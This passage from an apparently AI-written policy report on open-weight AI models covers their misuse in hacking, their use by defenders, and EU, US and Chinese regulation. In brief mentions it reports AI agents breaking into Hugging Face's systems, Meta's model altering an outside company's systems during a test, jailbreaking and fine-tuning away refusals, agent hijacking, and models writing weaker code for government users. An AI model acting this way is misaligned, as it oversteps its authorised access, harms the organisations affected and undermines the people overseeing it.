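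It is even harder to establish whether open weights made a difference. The Paypers reports that ARTEX probably reached the DeepSeek model through a reseller or relay service, so the attacker doesn't seem to have run the weights privately. Grok 4.6 is a closed model, and The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) notes that ARTEX can also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If DeepSeek had never published its weights, the attacker might have used DeepSeek's own service or relied on Grok. Open weights let many companies sell access to the same model, which makes a ban by any one of them less effective, but no public evidence shows that the attacker needed this choice of sellers.

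The case therefore supports the claim that criminals use these models but provides little evidence about marginal risk. The same is true of an earlier campaign. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), a report by the security company Hunt.io, describes an open folder that exposed attacks on government and financial systems in four countries. These attackers also combined a DeepSeek model with an American company's tool.

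Other signs of misuse are weaker. Within days of GLM-5.2's release, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The discussions show interest in jailbreaking the model but don't establish that anyone did damage with it. Axios also mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, but an open-source agent is a program that directs a model, and that model may be closed.

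### What defenders gain

Open weights can help defenders when closed models refuse. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate using leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. Axios reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. An investigator may have to give a model malicious code and ask exactly what it does, and a filter can easily misclassify that request as an attack.

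Openness clearly helped the defender here, because the closed alternatives had failed. The case also complicates the assumption that closed models are the safe baseline, since the intruders were OpenAI's own agents. But it is a single case, and no one has published how much faster GLM-5.2 made the investigation. Closed developers could reduce the problem by approving investigators in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, but that does little for a company that discovers a break-in at night and hasn't applied.

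Z.ai makes a broader case for GLM-5.3 as an "open shield". It says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in Linux, and that over 1,000 of the total are of critical or high severity. It also offers to scan open-source projects for bugs. These are the company's own figures, and finding flaws protects users only once the flaws are fixed.

More importantly, Z.ai could offer these scans without publishing any weights. Anthropic gave defenders a similar advantage by sharing Mythos Preview with selected organisations. A fair comparison has to treat benefits like harms, counting only what defenders gain from the release that they could not have got from a closed service. That includes private use on sensitive code, lower prices, and access for small organisations that no developer would invite. The security company Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first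 open-weight model it would recommend for security work close to the level of the best closed models.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on how quickly people install fixes. A software company can run a model on its own code before release and remove a flaw for every customer. But once the software is released, publishing a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then target anyone who hasn't installed it. GLM-5.3-Flash's $20.40 exploit shows how cheap such attacks have become. Many users would fail to install fixes even with a four-month head start, judging by how rarely the owners of exposed Ollama servers update them.

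*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that AI doesn't inevitably favour attackers or defenders. The advantage differs between tools, and people can influence it by choosing which tools to develop and release. This seems to describe the evidence better than a general claim for either side. A scanner that helps programmers repair their code mostly benefits defenders, while a model that builds exploits from published fixes is most dangerous to organisations that update slowly.

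### Amodei's reply and the supporters' answer

Amodei's July 2026 reply to the industry letter, published by Anthropic, accepts much of the case for open weights. He calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agrees that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he says this danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. His second concern is that powerful models could be misused or have flawed goals of their own.

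He disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defenders would then have to develop, manufacture and distribute vaccines or treatments, which he expects to take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

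He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed, and to use the results to determine how dangerous they are. He does not conclude that governments should ban open-weight models. He points out that a ban on their use by American companies would miss the terrorists and criminals he is worried about, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

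The letter's signatories also argue that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. Good evidence for this includes Anthropic's shutdown of two models for every customer in June 2026. In Hugging Face's case, the services were running but refused its requests. Open weights gave the company an alternative that no outside provider could switch off.

The signatories are right that dependence is a problem, but that doesn't refute Amodei's point about biology. A private copy of a model helps a hospital prepare for an outage, but factories and clinical trials still limit how fast a vaccine can be produced. Open weights also don't remove every shared weakness, since thousands of products may depend on the same flawed base model.

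In hacking, the signatories have real examples of open models helping defenders, and Amodei has good evidence that GLM-5.3 gives attackers new abilities, but neither side can yet count the attacks the release has caused or prevented. The balance is much clearer for abuse imagery, because the harm is documented and a better image generator does little to help anyone find victims or remove pictures.

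Amodei's argument about biology is plausible on the relative speed of attack and defence, but it also requires the model to supply something that an attacker lacks and couldn't get elsewhere. An attacker may have the instructions and still fail in the laboratory, or may already have a similar open-weight model, as OpenAI argued when it released gpt-oss. No documented biological attack bears on the question, and it would be dangerous to wait for one. The public tests are weak evidence, partly because CAISI did not check whether GLM-5.2's answers to sensitive biology questions were correct.

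## How laws and policies treat open-weight models

Governments have to decide how to treat open-weight models without a reliable measure of how much harm their release causes or prevents. They can set rules at five points between training and final use, and publishing the weights changes what a rule can achieve at each point.

| Where the rule applies | Example | What changes when the weights are public |
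|---|---|---|
| Training | Publish a summary of the training data | Very little, because the developer can comply before release |
| The release decision | Test the model for dangerous abilities | The developer can't undo a mistake |
| Hosting platforms | Remove a banned model | Existing copies keep working |
| Companies that use the model | Disclose which model a product runs on | These companies control the filters and logs, so only they can monitor use |
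| End users | Punish hacking and fraud | There may be no provider to notice the crime |

Laws designed for closed models often assume that the developer can monitor how people use a model and switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither for private copies. Legislators therefore have to impose duties that apply to the developer before release, or assign the duties to somebody else.

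### What the EU requires during training

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model and makes it available in the EU, even if that company is in China or the United States. Articles 53 to 55 relax some of these duties for open-source models, but not all of them.

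| Provider's duty | Ordinary open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Lifted | Applies |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Lifted | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
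| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Does not apply | Applies |

For a model to count as open source under the EU AI Act, its developer must publish the weights, with information about the architecture and how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data, so a model can meet the Act's requirements but not the Open Source Initiative's definition. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to negotiate separate terms. Some Chinese developers have recently adopted licences with this requirement for large users, so their models may not qualify.

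The exemption is based on the idea that publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. The Act's preamble states that this transparency doesn't extend to the training data, which is why the copyright and data-summary duties remain.

The exemption ends at systemic risk, which roughly means that a model is among the most capable and could cause serious harm across the EU. Publishing the weights may replace some paperwork, but it doesn't make a model any less able to help with a cyberattack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that line. A common estimate is:

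training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

The largest of the first Apertus models had 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would reach the threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many it used, but K3 probably exceeds the threshold.

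The United States has no comparable federal law. Its rules at the training stage are mostly meant to slow Chinese developers by limiting their access to advanced chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 against renting restricted chips through overseas data centres. American officials also want to stop distillation. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, even though his company has good reason to complain about the practice. Measures like these affect Chinese developers whether or not they publish their weights.

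### Duties at release that a developer can't meet afterwards

Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a systemic-risk model must track and report serious incidents. Article 93 also lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Anthropic could comply within hours by shutting down access, but Moonshot could not recall the existing copies of K3. The duty to keep a model secure also loses much of its purpose when anyone can download the weights.

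The Act's drafters saw part of this problem. The preamble says that early notice of a systemic-risk model is especially valuable if the developer plans an open release, because complying may be harder after release. Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements, also recognises that misuse is hard to monitor. It encourages open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to companies that will use the model. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Özcan and colleagues want the Commission's AI Office to develop tests specifically for open-weight models, so that these models don't get far less scrutiny than equally capable closed ones.

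California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and has no general exemption for open releases. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing the weights. A developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents it discovers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The law doesn't require state approval before release, so a developer that has met these duties can still publish the weights.

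SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. By the same estimate, K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach SB 53's threshold. Reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning also count towards the total, but K3 may well fall below the threshold even though it is one of the most capable open-weight models in the world. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. Both laws could also be hard to enforce against a foreign developer with no office or assets in the relevant state.

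Congress may change how far states can regulate AI. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state AI laws weaker than its own rules, according to Lau and colleagues. The bill had not become law by the start of December.

### From monitoring to the August 2026 exclusion

The U.S. government has mostly not restricted published weights. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of growing danger, and prepare to act if they appeared. NTIA made these recommendations under an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

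The Biden administration took a similar view of exports. *The open weight paradox* describes a January 2025 rule that would have controlled exports of some closed models' weights but excluded published weights. It makes little sense to require a licence for sending someone a file they can download, but the exclusion also meant that a developer could avoid the controls on a model by publishing it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

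The same exclusion seems to have returned in 2026. MacCarthy (2026) wrote in August, in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, that the administration's new voluntary safety review apparently left out open-weight models, partly because Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies had campaigned for it. The administration had disclosed little about the programme and could change the exclusion without new legislation.

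The government still tests some open-weight models that are outside the review. CAISI examined K3 before Moonshot published the weights and has since assessed GLM-5.3. But if a developer isn't part of a review before release, officials may have no way to ask for changes while the developer can still make them.

### Hosting platforms as a chokepoint

In June 2026, the United States issued an order on two of Anthropic's models. Lawfare describes it as the first time the country applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. Anthropic could comply because it controlled the servers. Within days, Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and run it. Even if Z.ai had later agreed to obey an American order, it couldn't have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

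Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy suggests two: download sites such as Hugging Face, and the cloud companies whose servers people use to run large models. Both groups include large American firms, which must obey American law.

Governments can probably restrict the largest models more effectively through cloud companies than through download sites, because few criminals own enough hardware to run K3. A model that fits on a laptop doesn't need a cloud company, and people can keep sharing copies after a download site removes it. Foreign hosts can also ignore American orders. In the South Korean bank breaches, the attacker apparently reached a DeepSeek model through a reseller or relay service. A government might want to regulate hosts to prevent this kind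 of access, but it would have to reach many intermediaries.

In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and additions to the Entity List were possible responses to Chinese distillation. The Entity List names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to export certain goods to. Z.ai has been on it since January 2025 under its other name, Zhipu. Americans still download its models freely, because the list restricts what they send to a company and does not cover files they get from it. By November, American officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies over distillation, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times.

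### Who answers for a modified model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that changes an open-weight model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If only the original developer knows how much computing that was, the company instead uses a third of the threshold for that type of model. For models with systemic risk, a third of the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

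For K3, that means training on roughly 5 trillion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens to try to teach filtered models dangerous biology, and removing refusals usually takes far fewer. So a company could strip K3's safeguards without taking on any of the provider's duties. The threshold is easy to apply and spares small businesses paperwork over minor changes, but it measures how much training went into a modification, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is.

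The Act has separate rules for finished products. It classes using AI to decide who gets a loan, for example, as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules take effect, a bank that builds such a system on an open-weight model for its own use will be responsible for the system's testing, records and human oversight. That is sensible, because the bank can monitor the system and the model's developer can't. But if the model is an ordinary open-source one, the Act also exempts its developer from having to give the bank information, so the bank may have to test the model without knowing much about how it was trained.

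The main US proposal for companies that use these models is disclosure. Reuters reported in November that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. Three people familiar with the plan described it as a way to discourage such use without banning it. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. As with Composer 2, customers would learn which base model's audits to look up, but not what the company's own training had changed. A rule that applied only to Chinese models would also leave customers uninformed about American ones.

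### The House committees' report

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China made the fullest official case against relying on Chinese models in a report published on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, reviewed company records, and heard from security officials and AI developers. The report has a classified annex, so outsiders can't assess all the evidence.

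The committees found that Chinese open-weight models are already common in the American economy. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from the marketplace OpenRouter, where 60% of the tokens in American requests in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees say that figures like this could drastically understate the use of Chinese models because they miss companies that run a model themselves. OpenRouter's figures could also overstate it, because many users of closed models buy access directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and don't appear in its data.

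Much of the demand for Chinese models comes from their lower price. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, though Uren points out that the committees didn't calculate the cost of self-hosting. The committees also found no American open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

Their warning about dependence draws on the case of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. American carriers bought its equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee expects AI models to be even harder to trace and remove. However, a downloaded model keeps working without its developer, whereas Huawei can stop supplying parts and updates for its equipment.

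The committees did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive data, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The committees' strongest evidence is about how widely companies use the models and why.

The report makes 12 recommendations. The main ones are to:

- ban Chinese-developed models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts;
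- remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them;
- launch a national initiative to develop American open-weight models, with public computing, shared testing facilities, government customers, and lawful access to leading American models for training;
- create standards for identifying a model's origin, including an AI bill of materials;
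- have the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, coordinate reports of AI-related incidents, and set up an independent board to investigate the serious ones;
- take tougher action against unauthorised distillation.

The ban would extend an existing order, made public in October, that keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian agencies' systems. The national initiative may be the most useful proposal, because it would give companies an alternative instead of only restricting what they use. It would also require the government to settle the question of lawful access to American models for training. Such access amounts to authorised distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic would probably resist.

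Congress had enacted none of the recommendations when the report came out. Democrats won control of the House and Senate in November's elections, so new chairs will replace the two Republican chairmen in January and decide whether to pursue the recommendations. Congress was already considering a related bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. It would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

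### What end users are responsible for

A person who runs a model for private purposes has almost no duties under the AI Act, because its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Ordinary criminal law still applies. For example, breaking into a bank's network is a crime whether or not the person uses a language model to do it.

The provider of a closed model can give the police its logs. If an offender runs a private copy of an open-weight model, investigators have to rely on traces the offender leaves elsewhere, as CrowdStrike did in the South Korean case, and a more careful criminal might leave none. Even when investigators identify the offender, that person may live in a country that won't cooperate.

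### Chinese support for open release

Chinese policy has strongly favoured open weights. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged countries to seize a "historic opportunity" in open-source AI and presented China as a provider of AI for the world's benefit, according to the Atlantic Council. The day before, 29 countries had set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", as the House committees note.

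Openness also serves a commercial purpose. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in 2025 that the company had to be open for people to use its models. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) argues that China is repeating its telecoms strategy by giving away the weights and selling the products and services around them.

In July, however, reports emerged that Beijing was considering export limits on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Uren suggests one reason is that a government that values control is unlikely to stay comfortable with letting anyone download powerful hacking tools. The Wire China also notes that Xi warned about the pace of AI in the same speech in which he praised open source. These reports describe deliberations, and Z.ai still published GLM-5.3's weights after a two-week delay in August. If limits come, they will affect only future models.

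China's existing rules do little about models' dangerous abilities. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to open and closed models alike, but Özcan and colleagues say they mainly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, a national standards body, has more recently recommended that open-source developers and communities work together to disclose risks and define prohibited uses.

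### Concerns about China and concerns about openness

American debates often mix worries about Chinese companies with worries about published weights. Comparing an American open-weight model with a Chinese closed one helps separate the two worries.

| Concern | American open-weight model | Chinese closed model, used through its developer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can't monitor or recall private copies | Yes | No |
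| Anyone can train away its refusals | Yes | No, unless the developer sells fine-tuning |
| It may contain hidden behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese law and content rules influenced its training | Not directly, unless it has a Chinese base model | Yes |
| Prompts go to a company in China | No | Yes |
| A Chinese company can cut off access | No | Yes |

Openness actually reduces the last two concerns, since an American company can run Qwen without Alibaba's involvement.

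Some of the evidence concerns where a model comes from. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites tests by Booz Allen, a consulting company, in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. It also cites CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, which found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than those built on leading American models. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so publishing the weights can't have been the cause. The Manhattan Institute also says there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor.

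The House chairmen drew the same distinction in a July letter to DoorDash, released by the House Homeland Security Committee. They accepted that Chinese open-weight models can offer good performance, low costs and an alternative to a few closed providers, but called for scrutiny of reliance on China and support for American open weights. The distinction is harder to apply to products. The Manhattan Institute says some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are built on Chinese models, and anyone writing a rule against "Chinese AI" would have to define when such a model stops being Chinese.

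### Mandatory testing of all capable models

MacCarthy wants the government to test capable models before release, whether they are open or closed, and Amodei also supports testing both. MacCarthy's best example is Meta, whose closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached an outside company's systems during a security test and altered them. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version. Publishing them is a business decision that would make the model impossible to recall, so it would be an odd reason to exempt the model from testing.

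Opponents reply that testing is pointless when criminals can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them. This isn't very convincing, because the developer of a closed model can ban the customer and repair the model. A better answer is to test the modified versions attackers would make, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If one is dangerous, the government can act before the weights are public.

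Enforcement across borders is much harder. An American agency can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model that fails safety tests, so MacCarthy would ban the model from American platforms and clouds. He compares this to gun control and to laws against copyright infringement and child abuse imagery, which governments enforce even though some people break them. An imperfect ban can still be worthwhile, but copying a file is far easier than obtaining a gun, and widespread online piracy shows how easily people can evade such bans. MacCarthy concedes that a lasting solution needs international cooperation, particularly with China. He argues that requiring safety tests for access to the American market would give Chinese developers a reason to take part.

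### Tiered release

Under a tiered system, the more dangerous a model is, the fewer people get its weights, though most models could still be fully open. Özcan and colleagues point to biomedical databases such as UK Biobank, which give sensitive data only to researchers who meet security standards.

Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, suggest sorting models into three zones. A developer could publish green-zone models, restrict or delay yellow-zone models, and suspend the release of red-zone models. To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-equipped attacker could make it do, and how well society could cope. They also argue that the threshold for treating an ability as dangerous should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because there are no filters or account bans to reduce the risk after release.

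The framework avoids treating a small translation model like one that can break into company networks, but it is voluntary and relies on developers to judge their own models. A developer that wants customers has a reason to choose the green zone. If one company restricts its weights while a rival in another country publishes an equally capable model, the restriction accomplishes little.

A strict tiered system would also concentrate power. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. The governments and companies that decide who qualifies for access would then control the most capable systems. They might be right to withhold a particular model, but outsiders would find it hard to check.

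### A safe harbour tied to scheduled releases

Leading American AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it if each company commits to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations.

Under the proposal, customers could base their plans on American releases, and hosts would compete to offer them at low prices. No government would have to ban a Chinese model or track down copies of it abroad. Because the proposal attracts users instead of restricting them, it depends less on foreign cooperation than mandatory testing does.

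The proposal depends on models that are good enough to compete with the best Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. The Manhattan Institute admits that the range of models meeting both conditions may be narrow. If Chinese developers keep publishing models with dangerous hacking abilities, an American model that passes a strict evaluation may not be competitive, and evaluators will be under schedule pressure to approve it anyway. Letting the largest AI companies cooperate more closely could also strengthen their hold on the market, even if smaller companies get better open models.

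### Procurement bans

A ban on Chinese models in government systems is the easiest of these proposals to enforce. The government can write the ban into its contracts and refuse to pay suppliers that break it, without controlling what anyone else downloads. It can also act before dependence on the models becomes expensive. Agencies handle secrets and essential services, so they have good reason to accept higher costs to reduce a risk that nobody can measure.

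To enforce the ban, agencies still need to know which models their software contains, which is difficult when suppliers rename and adapt them. Reuters reported in September that a US government website for searching proposed federal regulations was running an Alibaba model. A procurement ban may protect the government from a compromised model, but even full enforcement wouldn't limit misuse by criminals and others who don't sell to the government, or show that the American replacement is safe.

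### No new restriction

The Cato Institute argues that open models are not inherently more dangerous than closed ones, and that the greater risk is a government that favours one type over the other. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that banning Chinese models would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. Just Security expects export controls on open models to be porous, but recommends that developers choose how to release each model according to its risks. The open letter that Microsoft (2026) published also opposes prohibition.

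Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts eventual restrictions on open-weight models but argues against campaigning for a ban now. Such a campaign would fail, it says, and use up political support that AI safety advocates need for other things. It also holds that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, who otherwise depends on what a few companies permit. Waiting would let society keep that benefit if defenders manage to keep up with criminals. If criminals do cause serious damage with open-weight models, the essay argues that governments will respond quickly, probably before the damage becomes catastrophic.

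This is a strong argument against a general ban, and the point about ownership deserves more weight than it usually gets in debates about hacking. But it depends on a warning that comes early enough to respond. By the time a government reacts to the first serious attack, the model used will already be on thousands of computers, and a new law will only affect later models. Astral Codex Ten accepts that biological attacks could be an exception, because they are so rare that AI might become far more useful to an attacker before anyone attempts a small one. For models that could help with such attacks, testing before release has a clear advantage over waiting, because it can reveal the danger before a disaster happens.
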